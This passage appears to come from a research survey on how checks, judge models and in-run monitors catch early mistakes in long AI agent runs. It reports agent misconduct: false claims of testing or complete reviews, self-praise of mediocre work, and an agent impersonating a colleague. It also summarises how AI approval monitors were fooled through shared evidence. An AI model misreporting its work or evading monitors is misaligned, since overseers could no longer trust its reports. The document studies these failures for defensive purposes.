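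The study covers one system with one owner, on one type of computer. Wu sorted the incidents with Claude, which had also helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no independent annotator repeated the work. The frequencies could easily differ elsewhere. The collection also includes only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so the failures that stayed hidden longest may be missing.

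About 70% of the incidents were found because a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output, such as a summary that seemed shallow or an analysis that never arrived. This share may be unusually high, since the owner was paying close attention. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which automatically test individual pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the further checks, as they stood beforehand, would have fully caught none of them and could have given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the 15 involved a kind of fault that nobody had thought to check for. Wu then added checks and judged that these would at least partly block 13 of the 15 if the same kind of fault occurred again.

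## Which checks during the task catch an early mistake

Wu's assistant had hundreds of checks, but their number mattered less than whether a faulty system could pass them. An intermediate check is any test, comparison or review done before the task ends. It is informative about a mistake if correct work usually passes and work containing that mistake usually fails.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has made a certain mistake, and its work then passes a check. Let q be the chance of a mistake before the check, c the share of correct states that pass, and m the share of mistaken states that pass. Bayes' rule gives:

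- chance of a mistake after a pass = qm / (qm + (1 − q)c)

The table uses q = 10% and c = 95%.

| Mistaken states that pass (m) | Chance of a mistake after a pass | Chance of a mistake after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, a pass lowers the chance of a mistake to about 2%. In the last row, mistaken work passes as often as correct work, so the result is uninformative. Even the good check gives many false alarms, since 36% of the work it fails is correct.

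The tests in the invented migration belong in the last row. Their expected dates came from the same subtraction as the dates in the table, so the two match even if the time zone is wrong. The tests could still catch a coding error, so a check's usefulness depends on the mistake.

A checker's overall accuracy can hide how often it accepts mistakes. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, even though it accepts every mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a checker accepts the agent's actual errors. People can also accept mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because their generic checks did little to reveal whether a defect was there.

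A second check helps much less if it misses the same mistakes as the first. Suppose both checks have the rates in the first row. If their results are independent, passing the second check lowers the chance of a mistake from 2.3% to 0.5%. If the second check also passes 90% of the mistakes that the first one missed, the chance only falls to 2.2%. We expect this overlap when both checks use the same evidence.

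Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that every reliable way of fooling AI monitors that approve payments went through a source of evidence the monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

### The evidence behind each check

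The migration shows how much depends on the evidence a check uses:

| Check | Evidence it uses | Does it catch the time-zone mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent wrote | Dates calculated with the same subtraction | No |
| Row count | Number of calls in each table | No |
| Checksum of the charges | A number calculated from all the charges | No |
| Exact comparison with February's invoices | Records made before the migration | Very probably |
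| Re-reading the settings before converting | The time zone set in the old system | Yes, if the agent reads it correctly |
| A source for "times are in UTC" | The document that supports the claim | Yes, if something compares the two |
| A dated example fixed at the start | The company's own statement of a correct result | Yes |
| Self-review | The agent's earlier reasoning | Probably not |

Row counts and checksums test invariants, quantities the task should leave unchanged. They are quick to run and good at finding deleted or altered records, but the migration deletes no calls and changes no charges. The number of calls in each month is a better invariant here if the comparison is exact. The mistake moves some calls out of February and others into it, so a check that tolerated a 1% difference would probably pass.

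The agent might also reject the right invariant, that daily call counts should stay the same, because it expects the conversion to move some calls to a different day. A better check would be to count the stored calls by hour of the day, since the result would differ between UTC and local time. If customers mostly call between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., a column in UTC would show most calls between 15:00 and 23:00. A peak between 9:00 and 17:00 would be strong evidence that the times are local.

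Re-reading the actual state before acting often takes little effort. In the website run, where the agent built every page in the wrong folder, printing the current folder after step 2 would have exposed the mistake immediately.

Wang and colleagues describe another case from a simulated company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague, Mike Chen. It then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Both names were on the screen, so comparing the recipient with the instructions before sending would have caught the mistake. A harness can make such comparisons routine. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of the task outside the model's context and updates it with facts confirmed in the environment. The paper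 reports gains on Terminal-Bench and a desktop benchmark.

Another rule allows an agent to store a claim only with its source. Wang and colleagues discuss a case in which HyperAgent, a team of agents, was repairing an interactive slider in a plotting library. One agent ran a test script that opened a window, and the only output was a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem was resolved but added that the output shown was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the solution tested and ended the task. The harness could have rejected the word "tested" by requiring a link to a record of someone using the slider, because no such record existed. However, requiring a source doesn't catch a misreading of it unless something also compares the claim with the source.

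Requirements fixed at the start give later checks a standard that the agent can't change to suit its work. For the migration, the company could have specified that a call made at 2 a.m. on 1 March must appear under 1 March. A vaguer requirement, such as "all dates must be correct", would have left the agent to decide what correct means. The requirements can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues studied 59 runs of a system called CaptainAgent, and in about a fifth of them the failure began when the managing agent gave its team the wrong task.

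Self-review usually adds the least evidence. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that models that correct their own reasoning without outside feedback can fail to improve it, or even make it worse. Prompts for self-verification had a similar problem in the running-sum experiment. An agent may also report a review it did not carry out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues also cite, coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

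### Feedback from the environment

An agent can repair a mistake without recognising it if its environment gives good feedback. In software repair, Rahman and colleagues found that agents overlooked their first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made one. Agents doing terminal work, labelled "computer use" in the study, usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks.

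Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment. In software work, a failing test or an error report exposes the mistake, and a passing test confirms the repair. An agent can change its code in response to a failing test without writing that its original idea was wrong. This fits the earlier result that software agents recovered equally often whether or not they noticed the mistake.

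Those tests are also more informative than the ones in the migration. Many of them were in the repository before the agent started, so their expected results don't come from the agent's beliefs.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback because the tasks differ in other ways. Repairing a few lines of existing code may be easier than configuring a whole system. A better experiment would give the same agents the same tasks with and without test results.

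Feedback is also less useful when the wrong result looks normal. Wang and colleagues cite *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents reported 91% of explicit errors, but 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. The time-zone mistake is even harder to catch, because every tool works correctly and every value is a valid date.

### Which checks might have reached real failures

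For each of the 95 failed runs in their study, Wang and colleagues had Claude list every kind of control that would have observed the mistake and reached the corrupted state. It also chose the most direct one. The main results were:

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 74% | 11 |
| Requirements fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
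| Re-checking the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 |
| Sources for stored facts | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

These figures are judgments made from logs; nobody reran the agents with a control in place. The 74% means roughly that a judge would have had evidence of the mistake to find in that share of failures, not that it would have prevented them. This is close to the 72% of runs whose logs contradicted the mistake before the failure. Even the best judge models locate the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

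All 95 runs failed, so the figures also leave out false alarms. A judge that rejected all work would catch every failure in the sample. To tell whether a check is informative, we also need to know how often it passes correct work.

The ranking also depends on the tasks. Tests score poorly here partly because most runs answered research questions, which rarely have an automatic test. Wang and colleagues prefer tests to model judges for any requirement that a test covers. Recording a source for each stored fact applied to fewer runs but was most often the direct remedy, mainly because many agents had invented a fact and did not have to say where it came from.

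A check also has to lead to a repair, because detection alone achieves little. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses invented rates. At each step, sound work has a 3% chance of becoming corrupted, and corrupted work has a 5% chance of becoming impossible to repair. Without repairs, an agent has about a 5% chance of having sound work after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing corrupted work at each step, this rises to about 60%.

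### Voting on every step

Another way to catch errors is to repeat a step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

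The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

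Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct and k the required lead. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The chance that the correct answer wins is then:

- chance of a correct step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the task without an error. For the 20-disk puzzle:

| Single answers that are correct | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
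|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 34% | 99% |

A slightly larger vote lead greatly improves the chance of completing the puzzle, because voting corrects an error before any later step uses it. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of eight votes, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would have a 98% chance of completing the puzzle.

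However, the formula depends on independent errors. If the wrong answer is the most likely one, voting makes the correct answer even less likely to be chosen. For example, if an agent reads the time zone correctly in only 40% of attempts and a three-vote lead is required, the correct reading would win 23% of the time. All the votes come from the same model reading the same text, so voting can remove occasional slips but will reinforce a mistake the model usually makes.

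Meyerson and colleagues found some correlation between errors even in their simple puzzle. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, and more steps had two wrong first answers than independent errors would produce, especially when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The error rate was around 0.1% for short answers but rose to about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. The final system therefore discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again.

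Small steps make it likely that most answers will be correct and that the correct ones will match. A model that has to produce 1,000 moves in one answer is unlikely to produce the same correct sequence several times. According to the paper's cost formula, with 99% accuracy per move and the same required lead, giving each call 100 moves instead of one multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 multiplies the cost by about 23,000.

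The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting because each step has one correct answer under the given strategy, and software can compare answers exactly. Two good summaries of a contract would rarely have the same wording, so an exact comparison would usually treat them as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide whether answers mean the same thing, but that model can make errors too.

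The researchers also supplied the strategy and the division into steps. If the strategy had been wrong, every call would have followed it, and the wrong moves would have won the votes. The experiment is strong evidence that voting can control slips in carrying out a known procedure, but much weaker evidence about mistakes in choosing the procedure, the source of many early mistakes in ordinary agent work.

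### Checks in long coding runs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several accounts of harnesses for long coding tasks. AI Engineer (2026) describes an early version from November 2025 that turned the user's request into a list of features before the main work began. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left records for the next session. InfoQ (2026) quotes Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner who credits the approach's success to written feature specifications, enforced tests, regular saving of progress, and a start-up script that ensures each session begins with a working application. The script helps catch inherited errors because it tests the existing work before the agent adds to it.

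A later harness, described in an Anthropic engineering post, divides the work among three agents. A planner expands the user's short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what the finished work must do. One stage of a project had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would and checks its database. If the work falls below the threshold on any of the evaluator's main grading criteria, the generator has to revise it.

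The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions because an error in the specification could spread to everything built from it. The separate evaluator is there because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes video games. The single agent produced an application that looked reasonable, but characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The code connecting the characters to the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. The harness produced a game that the engineer could play, although the game still had faults, and the run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

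This is only one comparison, judged by the engineer who built the harness. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement, or the cost, came from the evaluator. It does show the advantage of testing what an application does instead of how it looks, because a few clicks in the running game revealed a fault that a screenshot would not have shown.

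In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious functions. The engineer read its logs for judgments he or she disagreed with and revised its instructions several times. Even then, the evaluator missed faults in less accessible parts of the applications.

The value of the checks changed with the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator tested each stage and found significant problems throughout the work. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the stages, ran the evaluator once at the end, and found it unnecessary for tasks the newer model could do reliably but still useful for harder ones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* similarly argues that a harness feature added to make up for one model's weakness may be unnecessary with the next.

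A single check at the end uses fewer resources but protects less against early mistakes. If the first component is wrong, the agent may build everything else on it before the evaluator runs. That may be acceptable for a game, which the agent can rebuild, but in the migration a check at the end would have come too late.

### Cost and placement

A check is worth running if the loss it prevents outweighs its own cost and the cost of false alarms. Let L be the loss avoided by catching the mistake, F the cost of investigating a false alarm, and C the cost of the check itself. With the earlier q, c and m:

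- expected benefit = q(1 − m)L − (1 − q)(1 − c)F − C

Suppose an uncaught mistake wastes 40 hours of work, a false alarm wastes one hour, and the check takes six minutes. With the rates from the first row of the opening table, the check saves about three hours on average when the chance of a mistake is 10%, and loses about seven minutes when the chance is 0.1%. It breaks even at roughly 0.5%. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience that a check can stop being worthwhile as a model improves. However, a larger possible loss can justify the check even for a very reliable agent.

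False alarms also accumulate. If an agent runs 30 independent checks and correct work passes each one 95% of the time, a perfect run has a 79% chance of triggering at least one alarm. With a 99.9% pass rate, the chance is 3%. Exact checks, such as whether a file exists or a message has the right recipient, are therefore much better suited to frequent use than a judge's general impression.

Many companies limit the problem by keeping runs short. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2026), in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But people's time is expensive, and keeping runs short loses much of the benefit of an agent that can work alone.

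Checks at regular intervals will often come too late. In the failed terminal runs, the median fix window was one step. A check every ten steps, starting at a random point, has a 10% chance of falling within a given one-step window. A later check could still rescue some runs, but if an action has destroyed the information needed for a repair, the check can only detect the loss.

The most informative checks make more sense just before actions that are hard to reverse or that a lot of later work will depend on. In the migration, the best moment is before the agent deletes the original column in step 12. Comparing a few dates with old invoices then would leave time to correct the whole table.

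The agent must also check the version it goes on to use. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may test one version of its work and release another. If the migration agent edits the table after comparing the dates, it needs to compare them again before deleting the column.

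## Using models to find the first mistake in a run

A run of 200 steps is too long for people to read routinely, so developers increasingly ask a judge model to look for mistakes. They may want it to detect whether a finished run went wrong, locate the step where it first did, or warn of a mistake during the run, while the agent can still recover. In the invented migration of customer records, a judge that rejects the finished work has detected the failure, and one that names step 7 has located the mistake. A warning is useful only if it comes before step 12, when the agent deletes the original column.

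### How well judges detect and locate mistakes

Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from 1,423 of their labelled runs. They gave six large models each complete run with a definition of a mistake, and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The table covers the software and terminal runs that contained a mistake:

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within 3 steps |
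|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

Every judge found the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs. An answer within three steps is often good enough for a person debugging a finished run, but the judges missed even that range about half the time or more. Human annotators also disagreed about the exact step in some runs, so some of the judges' wrong answers may be defensible, but this disagreement can hardly explain a score as low as 7%.

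The same answers show whether a judge can detect that a run contains a mistake at all. The rates for clean runs below follow from the published precision (the share of flagged runs that really contain a mistake) and recall (the share of flawed runs that the judge flags):

| Judge | Flawed software runs flagged | Clean software runs flagged | Flawed terminal runs flagged | Clean terminal runs flagged |
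|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 54% | 84% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

In software work, GPT-5.5 wrongly flags more than half of the clean runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 misses two thirds of the flawed runs. In terminal work, every judge model wrongly flags at least half of the clean runs.

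Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a mistake is much easier than locating it, especially in terminal work. They cite F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 88% for terminal runs and 70% for software runs. However, three quarters of the terminal runs in TRAVERSE contain a mistake, so flagging every run would score 86% there. Doing the same on the software runs would score 68%, so the best judges do only about two points better on either set.

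### Longer runs

Models located the first mistake most accurately in the bioinformatics runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time. The flawed bioinformatics runs had a median length of under 10 steps, compared with 23 or 24 in the other two kinds of work. Rahman and colleagues say that length also matters within each kind of work, but their preprint has an unfilled placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

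Better evidence comes from *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 judge models on 1,000 runs of agents answering questions, calling software tools and serving customers. Annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. On the longest quarter of runs in each set of tasks, the judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points on single steps and by 11 to 22 points in finding the first harmful step.

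Length may not be the only cause of the larger drop. A judge gets full credit for approving a run with no harmful step, and failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four task sets, so the longest quarter probably contains fewer runs on which full credit is easy to get. The runs are also short compared with typical terminal work, averaging between 3 and 16 steps.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, labelled 82% of steps correctly and found the first harmful step, or correctly found none, in 66% of runs. This judge and the best open-weight judge both labelled too many steps as helpful. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that finds nothing, because their value often depends on what the agent does next.

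### How Scout learned to locate mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small judge, Scout, from an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. Their labels marked steps as right or wrong but included no explanations. To get explanations, they gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it analyse every step. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched the labels.

Scout first learned to imitate these analyses, using 1,904 runs. It then went through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own high-scoring attempts more likely. Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and the researchers scored them against the human labels.

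The scoring rule needed care because most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. For a run that contains a mistake:

- step score = R_c × R_i

Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones. The table compares the product with a simple average of the two shares:

| What the judge does | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
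|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every step correct | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds 1 wrong step but also flags 9 correct ones | 67% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Finds 2 wrong steps but also flags 3 correct ones | 89% | 67% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

A judge that approves everything scores as well under the average as one that has begun to find mistakes, so training could easily settle on approving everything. The product gives a score of zero both to that judge and to one that flags every step.

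The product has a weakness early in training. If all four analyses miss every mistake, they all score zero and Scout has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore gave part of the reward for a correct verdict on the run as a whole:

- reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a clean run, the step score is 1 if Scout approves every step and 0 otherwise.

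Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger judges on 258 runs kept out of its training. It also located mistakes in the bioinformatics runs, although it had trained only on software and terminal work. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to locate mistakes. Some of Scout's advantage may come from learning the annotators' conventions, such as never counting passive reading as a mistake. The other judges had to infer these conventions from a short definition.

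### Choosing among finished runs

A judge can be useful even if nobody acts on the step it names. An agent can attempt the same task several times, and the judge can then pick the attempt most likely to be correct. Rahman and colleagues tested Scout in this way:

| Benchmark | Success in a single run | Success when Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
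| BixBench (bioinformatics) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the gain there is seven or eight tasks. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%. Choosing with Gemini 3 Flash gave 80.9%, slightly worse than a single run by Claude Opus 4.6.

The gain in software repair is less impressive than it looks in the table, because it is also measured against Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of the tasks in single runs, and using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge raised that to 77.4%, only three tasks out of 500 behind Scout. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which probably explains much of the difference between benchmarks. The researchers removed overlaps with the training data from the 258-run test but do not say they did the same for the software repair tasks, so familiarity with some of those tasks could account for part of the gain.

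Fan and colleagues found that step labels can improve this kind of choice. Their judge models chose one of eight attempts at each question in a set from GAIA. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose using only its predictions of which attempts would succeed, 56.6% of the chosen attempts succeeded. When it used step labels to choose among the attempts it predicted would succeed, the rate rose to 64.2%. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 77.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would mean that the step labels led to only four more successes.

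Choosing a good run does not undo damage done in any of the runs. If five agents migrate five separate copies of the customer database, the company can keep the copy with the right dates and discard the rest. But if they all work on the live database, the original column is lost as soon as one agent deletes it. If each agent also sends invoices, customers receive five sets no matter which run the judge picks. The chosen run may itself have done damage, as in the run where an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment and still solved its task.

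### Warnings during a run

A warning issued during a run can rely only on the steps taken so far. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 under this constraint. They cut 300 failed and 300 successful terminal runs at various points to get 2,659 partial runs. They then gave the monitor each partial run, without the outcome, and had it judge whether the run had already passed lock-in.

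When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that had passed lock-in. Given only the name of the task, it caught 18.2% of them. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. The effect depended on what had caused the decisive mistake:

| Cause of the decisive mistake | Caught with the task name only | Caught with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
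| A problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| A false premise | 15% | 32% |
| A gap in the agent's capability | 12% | 30% |
| An ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

A monitor can detect a broken environment from the error messages, but it can't detect that an agent has ignored a requirement unless the monitor has been given that requirement. The monitor should therefore have the full specification.

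The monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead over lock-in was zero steps. This is partly because it was asked whether a run had *already* passed lock-in, so a correct monitor would stay silent until then. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the same model could predict trouble. There was also little time for a warning, since the median fix window in these runs was one step.

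*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that few turns in failed conversations and agent runs bear strongly on the failure, and that these tend to come late. This is consistent with the finding that mistakes often come early, because the turn that reveals a failure may come long after the step that caused it. A monitor trained only on how runs ended may therefore learn to recognise late signs of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tries to avoid this by dividing a failed run at its first uncorrected critical error into a sound early part and a part already heading for failure. Better labels from people or judges who locate mistakes afterwards could therefore lead to earlier warnings.

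### Difficult tasks and failing runs

Monitors often get high scores by recognising difficult tasks. Researchers usually measure monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and published monitors often score between 0.85 and 0.94.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can get a high AUROC without reading any of the runs it scores. In one example, an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor gives every run of the easier task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the harder one a 90% risk. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it can't distinguish the agent's one failure on the easier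 task from its nine successes.

In a large collection of software runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 when the researchers compared runs from all tasks, but exactly 0.5, the level of guessing, within a single task. Monitors that read the first few turns of a run typically scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task. For agents based on Llama 3, scores rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, while for an agent based on Qwen3-Coder they stayed at the level of guessing.

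In a simulation, having a monitor stop suspicious runs to save computing helped only if the monitor scored roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within a task. Knowing which tasks were difficult was more useful for deciding where to spend a limited budget than for deciding which runs to stop.

Most of these monitors used fairly simple information, such as message lengths and error counts, so a strong language model that follows the agent's reasoning might do better. Zhao and colleagues argue that their monitor does not simply guess from task difficulty, because it flagged only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. But successful runs come disproportionately from easy tasks, so comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would be a stronger test.

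A monitor can also withhold its prediction until its confidence is high enough. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run early only when its predictor assigns a probability of at least 90% to success or failure. On two benchmarks of tool use, it stopped 45% and 37% of runs, predicted 84% and 90% of those correctly, and avoided 20% and 16% of all steps. Outside testing, a run that is likely to succeed still has to finish the work, so some of these stops would not be possible.

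### Why most alarms can be false

A judge that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms, because mistakes are rare. Suppose 3% of steps are wrong, which is about the rate after a correct step in the software runs. The judge catches 80% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones. In 1,000 steps:

- wrong steps flagged = 30 × 0.80 = 24
- correct steps flagged = 970 × 0.05 = 48.5
- share of alarms that are right = 24 / (24 + 48.5) = 33%

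Two thirds of the alarms are false. The table shows how much lower the false-alarm rate has to be before people can rely on an alarm:

| Correct steps flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

Alarms also become less reliable as agents improve. If only 1% of steps are wrong, the original judge's alarms are right 14% of the time. After a wrong step in a software run, about 40% of the next steps are also wrong, so the same judge's alarms would be right 92% of the time. This kind of judge is therefore much better at confirming that a run has already gone wrong than at catching the first mistake.

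A false alarm can do a lot of harm if it interrupts good work, but little if it only triggers a quick test or makes the agent reread a settings file. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict failure. When it predicted one, they either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Although the critic had an AUROC of 0.94 across tasks, every version of the intervention lowered the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 by at least 25 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of research questions.

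Let p be the agent's usual failure rate, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then:

- change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot test in a simulated household, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of its tasks. The intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones, which implies a 4.5-point gain in success rate. At the same rates, an agent that failed only half its tasks would lose 22 points. The 56% figure is rough because the agent had so few successes to spoil, but an intervention that helps a weak agent can clearly do serious harm to a good one.

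Much of the harm came from the interruption itself. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent solved 57% of questions on its own, 51% when the critic chose the moments to intervene, and 49% when interventions came at the same rate but at random moments. Nearly all the runs spoiled by intervention had one in the first two steps, when the agent was on course to succeed.

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would gain only 4 to 8 points with this method. Perfectly choosing the better of two finished runs would gain 7 to 11 points according to their results table, but 11 to 17 according to their text. They tested only simple interventions and fairly weak agents. A critic that could explain exactly what had gone wrong might do less damage, but when the MiniMax model wrote explanations for its own agent, the success rate fell further, from 37% to 25%.

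### Rewarding steps or outcomes

Judges can also help train agents. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, an agent attempts a task and receives a single score at the end. That score measures what the user wants, but success may be too rare for the agent to learn from. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each of 20 consecutive subproblems completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task that needed more than 12 million attempts for one success.

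An outcome reward also can't separate good steps from bad ones. If one mistake ruins a run of 100 steps, the other 99 receive the same low score. *ProCredit* (2026) points out that a single score discards how much progress the agent made and when. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that outcome rewards may also reinforce a mistake if the agent still happens to reach the right answer.

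A step reward scores each step separately. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an influential study by Lightman and colleagues, who found that supervising each step of a mathematical solution worked significantly better than supervising only the answer. That study required 800,000 human labels. Labelling agent runs in the same way would be very expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a judge score each action several times, using what happened next as evidence, and adds the average to the outcome reward:

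- reward for a step = outcome reward + average of the judge's scores for that step

It cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which this combination consistently outperformed outcome rewards alone for agents that used graphical interfaces, played text games and wrote code.

*AttnSR* (2026) assigns step rewards without a separate judge. It estimates which earlier steps mattered from the agent's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the next output. The final result determines whether training reinforces or penalises those steps. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this improved results at every stage of training and reduced the number of interactions by 29.9%. A further experiment showed that the benefit depended on which steps received the reward, not just on adding more rewards.

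The main objection is that step scores can be wrong, and an agent in training will learn to exploit the errors. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns reasoning problems rather than agents, warns that reward models can give high scores to wrong solutions whose steps read well. Its method therefore adjusts the step scores according to the outcome. False alarms are a problem here too, because the judge in the worked example would penalise two good steps for every bad one.

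Rewarding an agent for correct steps can encourage the wrong behaviour, even when the steps are labelled accurately. Fan and colleagues found that their smallest agent solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so avoided further mistakes. Training an agent to maximise that share could teach it to give up. Rewarding the total number of correct steps might teach it to add easy, unnecessary ones.

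Rahman and colleagues suggest that a judge like Scout could supply the step rewards for training agents, but they did not train an agent this way. The benefit would be smallest for mistakes the judge can't detect. In the migration, a judge might well approve the subtraction at step 7, and the result would pass a simple final test. The agent would then receive full reward from both the judge and the test, and training would make it more likely to misread the next time zone.

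## How often to save a checkpoint, and what restoring one repairs

Once a check or a judge finds a mistake, the agent needs a correct state to go back to. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state or workspace, can provide one only if it was saved before the mistake and includes whatever the mistake damaged.

### What a checkpoint contains

An agent's state lies in several places, and a harness may save only some of them. In the invented migration of customer records, the agent misreads the time zone at step 7 and deletes the original column at step 12. The table shows what happens if the company later returns a single part of the state to how it was before step 7:

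| Part restored | What this repairs | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The false belief disappears from the context | The original column is still missing |
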